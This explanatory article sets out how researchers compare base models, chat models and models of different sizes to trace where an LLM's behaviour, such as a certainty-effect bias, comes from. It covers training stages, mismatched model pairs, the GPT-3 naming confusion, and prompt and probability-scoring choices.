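# Comparing base models, chat models and model sizes to find where a language model's behaviour comes from

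## Base models, chat models and size series, and what comparing them can show

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and chooses one. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Models have from about a hundred million parameters to many billions. Psychologists and computer scientists now give these models the tests they give to people, such as personality questionnaires, logic puzzles and choices between gambles. The models' answers often resemble human answers, including the mistakes. Researchers run the same test on a model at different points in its training, and on models of different sizes, to find out where a behaviour comes from.

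### How developers make a chat model

The first and longest stage is pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text, mostly web pages, and train the model to predict each token from the tokens before it. Training raises the sum, over all positions t, of log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the actual token at position t. This rewards truth and sound reasoning only as far as they make text more predictable. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point to passages in an open pretraining corpus that work through a faulty solution to show students a common mistake, and pretraining also rewards a model for predicting those passages.

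Many developers finish pretraining with a shorter stage on cleaner or more specialised text, often including code, mathematics and text laid out as instructions. They usually call this stage mid-training, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. In *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) write that developers aim to use better data late in training, choose a suitable schedule for the size of the weight updates, and enable the model to handle longer passages. The model is still trained to predict the next token.

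The result is a base model. If you give it a question, it may answer or continue with a second question, since both happen in real text. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into a chat model, which answers as an assistant.

Post-training commonly starts with instruction tuning, on pairs of instructions and good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but, as Chan and colleagues explain, it is scored only on the tokens of the response. Instruction tuning therefore rewards imitation of good answers. A chat template uses special tokens to mark which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. Preference training uses two responses to the same instruction, one of which people or another model judged better, and widens the gap between log p(better response) and log p(worse response). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language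 model directly on such pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model towards high scores. Both methods reward whatever the judges like, which may include caution or agreeableness as well as accuracy.

The last common stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model gets a reward only if a check confirms that its answer, for example to a mathematics problem, is correct. Preference training and reinforcement learning had different effects on their largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. Preference training raised its score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares chat replies, from 30.4 to 49.8, while its score on the MATH problem set fell from 63.4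 to 59.9. Reinforcement learning then raised the mathematics score to 67.3 and the chat score only to 51.4.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in mid-training and another 50 or 100 billion to lengthen the passages the models can handle. For the version with 32 billion parameters, these stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. Post-trained models can have quite different training histories. Of the several Olmo 3 models made from the same base, one writes out its reasoning before it answers, another answers directly, and a third skipped instruction tuning and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning.

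Companies with the strongest models publish much less. In a two-sentence summary, Anthropic (2026) says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large and diverse datasets, then did substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant with the values in the company's constitution, a published account of how Claude should behave. Most of the comparisons therefore use model families whose developers have released the weights of both the base and chat versions.

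### An answer with several possible causes

Suppose a researcher offers a chat model $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, and the model picks the $3,000. The gamble pays more on average (0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200), but a cautious person could still defend that choice. The problem appears when a second question cuts both chances to a quarter of what they were, offering a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000. People then tend to switch to the $4,000.

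Someone who consistently weighs prizes by their chances would not make both choices. If u is what a prize is worth to the chooser, and winning nothing is worth zero, then taking the sure money means u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so the same person should also take the $3,000 in the second question. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this certainty effect in people in 1979. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) used prompts to test language models for the effect and found it to be stronger in fine-tuned models than in their base versions.

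A chat model might show the effect because its pretraining text is full of people who take the sure thing and advise others to do the same. The assistant training could also be responsible, if the people who rated responses preferred prudent financial advice. Size may matter too, since a small model might not reliably multiply 0.8 by 4,000, and a large one might reproduce human attitudes to risk more exactly. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) also considers chance, because two runs of the same fine-tuning with different random seeds (the numbers that fix, for instance, the order of the data) produce slightly different models. A researcher who tests only the finished chat model cannot tell which of these explanations is right.

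### The two comparisons and the patterns they can produce

One comparison is between a chat model and the base model it came from. The other is across a size series, which is several models of one family that are meant to differ only in their number of parameters. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) combined the two in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, calling them "shaping up" and "scaling up". The BLOOM models they tested come in six sizes, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, each in a raw and a fine-tuned version. This also lets a researcher check whether fine-tuning affects small models differently from large ones. Across five sets of tasks, the fine-tuned models gave more correct answers than the raw ones. They also gave more wrong answers, because they avoided fewer questions.

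Researchers often compare bias across models by giving each model a bias score, which is the rate at which it picks the target answer in the biasing version of a question minus the rate in the neutral version. For example, a model that takes the $3,000 in 90% of the questions where the money is certain, and in 70% of those where it is not, has a bias score of 0.20.

| Pattern | What the $3,000 test would show | First reading |
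|---|---|---|
| Present in both | Base and chat model have similar positive scores | The behaviour comes from pretraining, and post-training left it alone |
| Only after fine-tuning | The base model scores near zero, the chat model well above | Post-training created the behaviour or brought out something latent |
| Lost after fine-tuning | The base model scores well above zero, the chat model near zero | The behaviour comes from pretraining, and post-training removed or masked it |
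| Growing with size | Scores rise from the smallest model to the largest | The behaviour depends on something that larger models learn better, possibly a human habit |
| Shrinking with size | Scores fall towards zero | The behaviour came from a weakness of small models, such as poor arithmetic |
| Reversing with size | Small and large models have scores of opposite sign, or a rise turns into a fall | At least two processes are at work, and their balance changes with size |

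Researchers call it inverse scaling when larger models do worse on a test. The term describes a trend, but applying it also requires a judgement about what counts as worse. If the certainty effect grows with model size, someone who wants rational choices would call that inverse scaling, while someone who wants a model of how people choose would call it progress.

Published results fit several of these rows. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether a misleading cue in the prompt changes a model's answer. In four of five base models, the cue changed the answer on far fewer question pairs than in the chat version, only about 0.2 to 4% as many. This is close to the "only after fine-tuning" pattern. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used models to predict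 what people had done in hundreds of experiments. They found the opposite pattern, with the base model predicting better than its post-trained version in almost every pairing. The effect of model size can depend on what is measured. Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, review some studies in which larger models fit human reading times worse than smaller ones, and others in which larger models fit brain responses to words better.

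The right-hand column gives only first interpretations. The "Only after fine-tuning" row is the easiest to over-interpret, because a base model can carry information that it doesn't use in its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) looked for such information in six base models and their post-trained versions, using probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. When the task was to judge whether statements containing a negation were true, the probes had perfect or near-perfect scores in every model, yet several base models answered badly until post-training fixed their answers. Someone who saw only the answers would have concluded that post-training taught those models to handle negation. On a second task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the models' answers on average distinguished the two less well after post-training.

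The effect of fine-tuning can vary with the behaviour. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that some intuitive biases of early GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, while instruction tuning gave other models biases that their base versions lacked. The effect can also vary with the model family. *Whose Norms?* (2026) measured whether models side with a cultural norm or with a person's own preference. Instruction tuning moved Llama strongly and Qwen mildly towards personal preference, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norm. A result from one family is therefore evidence about that family's training recipe, and isn't enough to support a claim about fine-tuning in general.

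### Why the comparison is a control, and why human psychology has no equivalent

A base model is close to an experimental control, which matches the treated case in everything except the treatment, because its chat model began as an exact copy of it, with the same design, pretraining text and weights. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) uses this match to compare post-trained models with their base versions. The post-trained models' estimates of human perspectives varied much less but had a larger systematic error.

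A psychologist who suspects that schooling made someone cautious cannot test that person as they were before school, and has to compare them with someone else. Such comparisons are a problem even with animals. In the classic experiments on learned helplessness, one dog could end a series of electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks and had no control over them. The psychologist Russell Church objected that the two dogs are different individuals, so ending each shock when the first dog presses suits that dog's behaviour better than its partner's. Testing more pairs does not remove this bias. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, repeated the design with pairs of copies of a small language model. The copies in each pair were identical at the start, so only the manipulation and random draws could make them differ.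 In all eight of the first pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its own answers later learned a new task faster.

Researchers can also change the training data while holding the model constant, which they could not ethically do with children. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) describes this method, called controlled rearing.

A base model can also serve as a control, as Trott and colleagues explain. If a model trained only to predict text reproduces an effect, the statistics of language are enough to produce it. A chat model cannot support that conclusion, because it is also trained on preference rankings and curated responses, which reflect people's judgements about what a good answer is.

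### When something else differs

Comparing two models isolates the cause of a difference in their behaviour only if the models differ in a single respect. Released models seldom fully meet this condition, because their developers built them for practical use rather than for experiments.

A base model may already have been trained on assistant data. In the Olmo 3 mid-training data that Ettinger and colleagues list, about 6% of the tokens are instruction data and about 8% are written-out reasoning, nearly all of it produced by other models. Part of the instruction data comes from the set used to instruction-tune Tülu 3. Qwen2.5's developers used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, according to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. If such a base model takes the sure $3,000, the habit may still have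 come from an assistant, so finding it in both the base and chat models is no longer clear evidence that it came from human text.

The same wording can also be a different test for a base model, which may not be attempting the task at all. Post-training combines several methods, so a gap between a base model and its chat version can't be traced to instruction tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning unless the developer also released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the stages in between. *From Fallback to Frontline* calls its own base-and-chat evidence soft, and says a firmer test would keep pretraining fixed and try a range of post-training recipes.

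Models in a size series can also differ in how much data they were trained on. In the figures that Zhou and colleagues compiled, the two smaller models of the first LLaMA series were trained on 1.0 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. Among the fine-tuned BLOOM models, the one with 1.1 billion parameters received about 0.5 billion tokens of extra training and the one with 1.7 billion parameters about 8.4 billion. If a bias grows with model size in either series, the cause could be the additional data rather than the size.

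## Choosing models that differ in only one respect

Two models make a fair comparison only if the researcher knows what their developers did differently. The researcher therefore starts with the documentation, finds out which checkpoint the chat model was trained from, and lists everything else that changed. A model family whose developers have published their data and intermediate checkpoints is a better choice, because other people can then check the list.

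### Establishing where a chat model came from

Developers usually name the checkpoint a chat model was trained from in a technical report or on the page where they publish the weights. The base and chat models must match in both version and size. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* matched five pairs this way, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. The researchers also used the chat model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) for both models in each pair, so the two received the same input and differed only in their weights.

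A model family can have more than one candidate for "the base model". Ettinger and colleagues tested the smaller Olmo 3 model (7 billion parameters) after each stage before post-training. On their mathematics tests it scored 23.5 after pretraining, 59.8 after mid-training and 54.4 after a stage that trained it to handle longer passages. Post-training began from the last of these checkpoints. Anyone who compared the chat model with the first checkpoint would credit post-training with about 31 points that the model had gained earlier.

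Comparing models in a size series requires checking for more possible differences, including how much text each model was trained on and in what order, the network design, the training settings, and whether a larger model was used to help train a smaller one.

### What the open families make possible

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained the Pythia models for comparisons of this kind. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same public text collection, the Pile, in the same order. The researchers saved 154 checkpoints of each model, at short intervals early in training and then every 1,000 steps, and published a tool that reconstructs the training data used up to any given step. By their count, as few as eight checkpoints had been released for some BLOOM models, and as few as two for some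 models in Meta's OPT family.

With this material a researcher can change part of the training and leave the rest alone. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training on text in which they had made most of the pronouns feminine, and the models showed less gender bias on the target benchmark. The original and altered runs were identical until the text changed, so comparing them gives better evidence of a cause than comparing two finished products. The checkpoints also show when an effect appears. About 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on tasks whose terms were common in the training text. The smaller models largely lacked this pattern, so a researcher who tested only small models or only early checkpoints would have missed it.

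Biderman and colleagues also trained a second copy of each model on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, to let researchers study the effect of repetition. The Pythia models suit questions about how a behaviour develops during pretraining. But they are all base models, so a researcher who wants to study the effect of assistant training on them has to do that training first. They were also trained on 300 billion tokens, a sixtieth of the number used to train Qwen2.5.

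*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes both the pretraining and post-training of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The base and chat models are public, along with the training data, code, logs and thousands of checkpoints. For post-training, Walsh and colleagues adapted the recipe of Tülu 3, for which the data and the checkpoint after each post-training stage were already public. The Tülu 3 models started from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not released. A researcher can therefore compare similar post-training on two base models, only one of which has public pretraining data. The post-training is not identical, because Walsh and colleagues preferred data with permissive licences and extended the reinforcement learning to several rounds.

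With Olmo 3, a researcher can also compare different kinds of post-training on the same base model. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so they show what that method does on its own. Ettinger and colleagues removed any reinforcement learning data that overlapped with the earlier training text. They point out that most open research on this method uses models whose earlier training data is secret and may contain the test questions. Even so, RL-Zero tests reinforcement learning on a model that had already been trained on assistant-style reasoning, some of it written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

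Base weights have become harder to get for large models. In May 2026 Binz and colleagues could still assemble base and post-trained pairs from Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, and they followed the Qwen family as far as Qwen3.5, but they noted that the latest Qwen generations have no base models in the larger sizes. Qwen3, for example, has a public base model with 8 billion parameters but not one with 32 billion. Ettinger and colleagues list Marin, Apertus, K2-V2 and their own models as families with public training data. Apertus and K2-V2 both include a base and a chat model with 70 billion parameters, so they are useful for checking results from smaller models.

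### Base models that have already learned from assistants

As the Olmo 3 data shows, a base model has not necessarily learned from human writing alone. Qwen2.5 is another well-documented example. The Qwen team at Alibaba enlarged the pretraining data from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens, and its *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes how chat models from the previous generation helped:

- They scored samples of text for quality, and the team used the scores to filter the data.
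- They sorted text by subject. The team then cut back e-commerce, social media and entertainment, and added more technology, science and academic research.
- Two of them, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, wrote new text, mainly on mathematics, code and general knowledge.

The team then filtered the new text with reward models, the kind of scoring model that RLHF uses. So judgements about what makes a good answer had influenced Qwen2.5 before its own post-training started. The change in topics also matters to psychologists, because people do much of their everyday arguing and advising on social media.

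Qwen2.5's pretraining data also included model-written text from a sister project, Qwen2.5-Coder. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes large synthetic datasets written by an earlier code model, CodeQwen1.5. For *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), Tencent generated instructions, made them harder, had specialised models answer them and added the filtered results to the pretraining data. *FineInstructions* (2026) goes further and trains models from scratch on synthetic pairs of instructions and answers, using only pairs that a separate model grades 4 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5. A model trained this way has no base-model stage in the usual sense.

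Ettinger and colleagues ran their mid-training with and without assistant data (instruction data and written-out reasoning), keeping the number of tokens the same. The model trained with this data averaged 50.7 across their base-model tests, compared with 48.8 for the model trained without it. In mathematics, the scores were 48.7 and 43.1. These tests measured abilities, but the same experiment with bias scores would show how much of a base model's apparent bias comes from assistant data.

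Knowing that a base model was trained on instruction data or text from chat models doesn't settle where its behaviour came from. Walsh and colleagues mid-trained OLMo 2 on instruction data from the FLAN collection and on mathematics text written by GPT-4o and a Qwen chat model. Yet the OLMo 2 base model seldom followed the misleading cues in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, whereas the Qwen2.5 base model followed them at least as often as its chat version. The difference might come from Qwen's pretraining data, but comparing the finished checkpoints cannot test that.

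A base model that produces chat-template markers without being asked has almost certainly been trained on chat transcripts, but a base model that doesn't produce them may have been trained on transcripts too. When Ettinger and colleagues included the markers in a mid-training experiment, the model kept producing them in its answers, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. They removed the markers and separated the turns with blank lines, so the Olmo 3 base model was trained on many assistant conversations that contained no markers.

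The surest way to avoid AI-written text in a base model's training data is to choose a model trained on old data. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a pool of web text from before 2023 probably has little AI-written content, and the share in newer crawls is likely to grow. The Pile, for example, dates from 2020. If a model family has public checkpoints, a researcher can also use one from before mid-training. That checkpoint will have been trained on less AI-written text, but it will be much weaker, as the mathematics scores of Olmo 3 show, and a weak model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being studied. It makes sense to test the checkpoints from before and after mid-training and report both results.

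### When models of different sizes also differ in other ways

Developers of a family usually try to make each size as good as possible, and the best settings for a small model may not be the best for a large one. The OLMo 2 models show how many differences can build up, even in a family with unusually full documentation. These are the figures from Walsh and colleagues:

| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
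|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in training | 4.05 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 6.6 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 580 | about 430 | about 205 |
| Highest learning rate (size of weight updates) | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |
| Type of attention | Multi-head | Multi-head | Grouped-query |
| Mid-training runs averaged into the final model | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Attention relates each token to earlier ones, and grouped-query attention shares some of the computation to save memory. The largest OLMo 2 model was trained on the most text in total but the least per parameter, so neither amount is constant across the series.

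Mid-training can raise a smaller model's score above that of a larger model that has only been pretrained. After pretraining alone, the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 58.9 on Walsh and colleagues' tests, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.0. Mid-training raised the smaller model's average to 62.9. Comparisons across sizes therefore need checkpoints from the same stage of training.

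Olmo 3's two sizes are closer to a matched pair, since the smaller model was pretrained on about 5.9 trillion tokens and the larger on 5.5 trillion. But Ettinger and colleagues made the larger model by averaging the weights of two mid-training runs, which raised its mathematics score by 2.9 points over one run and 1.6 over the other. The smaller model came from a single run, because averaging had not helped it in early experiments. Qwen2.5's models differ in design as well as size. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the model with 3 billion parameters has 36 layers and the one with 7 billion has only 28.

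Distillation causes a different problem. Developers train a small model (the student) to match a larger model (the teacher), rather than training it only on the token that actually came next. They raise the sum, over every possible next token v, of q(v) × log p(v), where q(v) is the teacher's probability for v and p(v) is the student's. The student therefore learns which other tokens the teacher gave high probability, along with the teacher's mistakes and habits.

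Google distilled the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters from a larger model, but trained the one with 27 billion in the ordinary way. Meta made the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters by pruning (removing parts of) the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, then training them partly on the predictions of the Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues tested both Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. If two such models take the certain $3,000 equally often, size may have no effect on the habit, or the small model may have learned it from the large one's predictions. Telling which is true would require a small model that wasn't trained on a larger model's predictions.

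Pythia avoids most of these problems. Biderman and colleagues trained every model on the same text in the same order, and kept the number of tokens per training step constant, although standard practice was to use far fewer for small models. They accepted that some choices might make individual models worse, but found that the models still performed about as well as OPT models of the same size. The models still differ in more than size. The learning rate falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest, and the model with 410 million parameters has more layers than the one with a billion. No size series is perfectly controlled, because making a network larger means changing something specific about it, such as its depth or width.

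### How product names misled researchers about GPT-3

Model names can suggest that one model was made from another when it wasn't. OpenAI sold access to a series of models with "davinci" in their names. One of them, text-davinci-002, was neither made from the original davinci nor trained with RLHF, but for much of 2022 many researchers treated it as the RLHF version of davinci.

| Name | What it was | Starting point |
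|---|---|---|
| davinci | The original large GPT-3 base model | None |
| code-davinci-002 | A newer base model, trained on text and code | None |
| text-davinci-002 | A model fine-tuned on good responses | code-davinci-002 |
| text-davinci-003 | An improved successor, trained with RLHF | code-davinci-002 |
| davinci-002 | A later base model that replaced davinci | None |

In 2022 a researcher who writes as janus compared davinci with text-davinci-002 in a forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Mode collapse here means that a model puts nearly all its probability on a few continuations. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same answer each time, often with more than 99% probability on the next token. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002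 strongly preferred 97. Raising the temperature setting, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, produced nonsense before it produced varied answers.

The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Janus later learned from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls RLHF the core technique behind its instruction-following models and mentions only in a footnote that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI later disclosed that this method, which it called FeedME, was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model responses that human raters had scored 7 out of 7.

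RLHF could still have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. A commenter on the correction reported asking Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, which models had written the highly rated responses. Leike said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their habits by imitating their responses. The records were not detailed enough to trace its observed behaviour to a training method.

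The original comparison also used the wrong base model. OpenAI's model index lists code-davinci-002 as the base of text-davinci-002, so the comparison had changed the pretraining along with the fine-tuning. The index became public only after text-davinci-002 had been in use for some time. A Microsoft employee quoted it in reply to Hiroaki Machida's question *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* (2023).

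A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, first made the same error, then switched to code-davinci-002 after readers pointed it out. It found that text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF, did not settle on 97. Fine-tuning seemed to make text-davinci-002 collapse on two of the prompts, but the base model's answers were not consistently more varied across all the prompts tested. One reader objected that text-davinci-003's poems were far more alike than those of text-davinci-002. The post measured variety one token at a time, which can miss stories that are worded differently but all end the same way. The evidence is too mixed to support a general claim about RLHF in either direction.

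The fine-tuned model text-davinci-002 is easily confused with davinci-002, an unrelated base model. OpenAI's *davinci 002* page describes davinci-002 as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models, but it can't be used in place of davinci to repeat the old experiments, because Microsoft's *davinci 002* page describes it as smaller and faster. Recording the exact model identifier, the date, and the document that links the chat model to its base helps avoid such mix-ups.

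### What a closed model can still show

When a company offers only the finished chat model, outsiders can measure its behaviour but cannot tell which stage of training produced it. Likewise, if the model shows no certainty effect, the base model may never have had one, or post-training may have removed it. Comparing two releases from the same company doesn't help much, since the newer one may have a new base model as well as new post-training.

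The developer of a closed model can compare it with its base model, and sometimes publishes the result. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well after RLHF, as the follow-up post acknowledges. Outsiders could not repeat that test without the base model, but they can look for the same change in an open model family. Finding it there would make the explanation more plausible for the closed model but would not confirm it, because the closed model's developer may have used different data, different methods or a different order of training.

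## Putting the same question to a base model and a chat model

A researcher with a matched pair of models still has to decide how to ask the question, and most ways of asking suit one model better than the other. The choices include whether to give both models identical text, use the chat template, or include worked examples, and whether to read the answer from what the model writes or from the probabilities it gives to a fixed list of answers. Each choice can widen or narrow the measured gap between the models.

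### Identical text or a format suited to each model

Giving both models identical text is the stricter control, because then only the weights differ. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) used the same plain prompt for the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 and measured how far each model's preferences agreed with a reference ordering. It then repeated the measurement with Qwen's chat template. The chat model agreed with the reference more than its base model did at every size and in both formats, but for the chat models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the average margin was much larger with the template.

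Giving both models plain text favours the base model, because the chat model was trained to answer in a chat template. Giving each model its own format is fairer, but then a difference in their answers could come from the format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) had to use separate formats for Qwen3's second-smallest pair, at 1.7 billion parameters, because the base model produced gibberish when given the chat template. The base model got each question after a short plain instruction, and the chat model got it in the template. On questions that invited introspection, the word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the chat model's answers and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. The paper acknowledges that some of that gap may come from the template, and suggests a cleaner test in which the base model is shown examples in a matching question-and-answer format.

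### Chat template or none

Using the chat template may not help, even when a model can read it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions with and without their chat templates, keeping the prompt's content the same. All six were less accurate with the template, most by a large amount. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that the choice of template significantly changed the results of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model.

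Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured whether base models answer questions at all. They gave six base models 500 mathematics problems and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response was an answer, regardless of quality, or just a continuation of the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often after a plain-text introduction describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. The Qwen2.5 models did best with the bare question, which they answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered bare questions least often, so Liu and colleagues called it a nearly pure base model.

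They then tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models in four formats. These are the average scores on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Format | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Introduction describing a user and an assistant | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The larger model could do some of the mathematics despite its score of 0.0, since the same weights scored 38.2 on bare questions. It did better than the smaller model in three formats and worse in the fourth, so a researcher who used only the fourth would have reported inverse scaling. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why the bare question worked best.

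The answering rate, or how often a model responds to the question, is also a good way to choose a format. It doesn't depend on which answer the model gives, so the researcher is less likely to pick the format that produces the result they hoped for.

### Worked examples or none

Worked examples show a base model what kind of text should come next without changing its weights. They usually help a base model more than a chat model, which has already been trained to answer questions. But each example needs an answer, and if the examples for a test of the certainty effect show someone taking the guaranteed money, the model may copy that choice along with the format.

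Itzhak and colleagues avoided this by using unrelated choices, such as whether to buy a white shirt or a black one. For a logic test, they used simple arithmetic conclusions, for instance about how many sodas a customer could afford. They chose the examples at random from a pool of five for each bias. Most of their base models still showed little bias, but the certainty-effect score of the Mistral base model rose from 0.03 to 0.31.

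Examples about shirts can still influence the answers. Chan and colleagues point out that a model may pick up only surface patterns from examples, such as the format or how often each label is the answer. If "Option 2" is the answer in four out of five examples, the model may favour that label. Balancing the labels and giving both models the same examples helps.

### Generated answers or the probabilities of fixed answers

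Reading what the model writes shows a researcher what a user would see, but it favours the chat model, which usually names an option. In early trials, Itzhak and colleagues found that their base models tended to keep asking questions instead.

One remedy is to repeat each question until the model has given enough valid answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with survey questions in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, collecting 50 valid answers to each question from each model. This gives every model the same number of answers, but doesn't show how often each model failed to give one. Chat models can also fail by refusing. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. One Llama 2 chat model declined to choose in most cases, and they left it out of the results.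 A researcher who discards invalid answers should report how many there were, because the questions a model answers may not be representative of the full set.

The alternative is to list the possible answers, compute the probability of each and count the most probable as the model's choice. This method always produces a choice, which favours the base model, but it does so even when the model would almost never have given any of the listed answers. Suppose a model gives "Option 1" a probability of 2% and "Option 2" a probability of 1%, with the other 97% going to further questions and unrelated text. The method counts Option 1 as the model's choice. Reporting the total probability of the listed answers, here 3%, would reveal the problem.

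The two methods can give quite different results for the same model. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) tested whether base and chat models could tell plausible events from implausible ones, using both the probability a model gave to each sentence and its answer when prompted for a judgement. The sentence probabilities gave consistent results across models. With most of the prompts, most models scored at or below chance, even though their probabilities showed that they had much of the relevant knowledge. Instruction tuning sometimes made the probabilities less sensitive to plausibility. A researcher who used only prompts would miss that loss, and might credit tuning with knowledge that the base model already had.

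Itzhak and colleagues scored base models by the probabilities they assigned to fixed answers, and chat models by the text they generated. The Mistral chat model also received its chat template and an instruction to give only its choice. The comparison therefore varied how the models were tested as well as how they were trained.

### Correcting for answers that are likely whatever the question

When a language model is given a list of possible answers, it may assign the highest probability to a common phrase that fits the question badly. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the right answer, but the model spreads its probability over everything it could write, including "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Those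 other wordings take probability away from "whirlpool bath", which is already a rare phrase.

Their correction asks how much the question raised the probability of each answer. With the baseline that Itzhak and colleagues used for their base models, the formula is:

score = log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | "Answer:")

The first term uses the full question. The second uses only the word "Answer:", so it measures how likely the model is to give that answer when it has seen no question. For an invented case, let Option 1 be the certain $3,000 and Option 2 the 80% chance of $4,000:

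| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the full question | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability after "Answer:" alone | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Question multiplied the probability by | 4 | 2 |
| Score (natural logarithm) | 1.39 | 0.69 |

The model would write Option 2, the gamble, but the correction changes its choice to Option 1, the certain money, because the question made that option more likely than usual. Both results are valid, but they measure different things, so it is a problem to use the corrected choice for the base model and the generated choice for the chat model. Itzhak and colleagues applied the correction to their chat models in a small-scale check and got similar results.

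The correction subtracts the same amount from an option's score in the biasing and neutral versions of a question, so it can't create a bias score if the wording has no effect on the probabilities. But it can reveal an effect that was too small to change the uncorrected choice, or hide one that did change it.

Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. It gave the best result, or tied for best, on 62.5% to about 87% of the datasets, depending on the model. It raised the largest model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another set, ARC Easy. Holtzman and colleagues think that many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which are likely even without the question, so the correction removes a useful clue. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the ending of a passage,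 averaging the log probability over each ending's tokens worked best. A choice between gambles has no right answer to test the methods against, as these datasets do, so it is safer to choose the method in advance and report the results with and without the correction.

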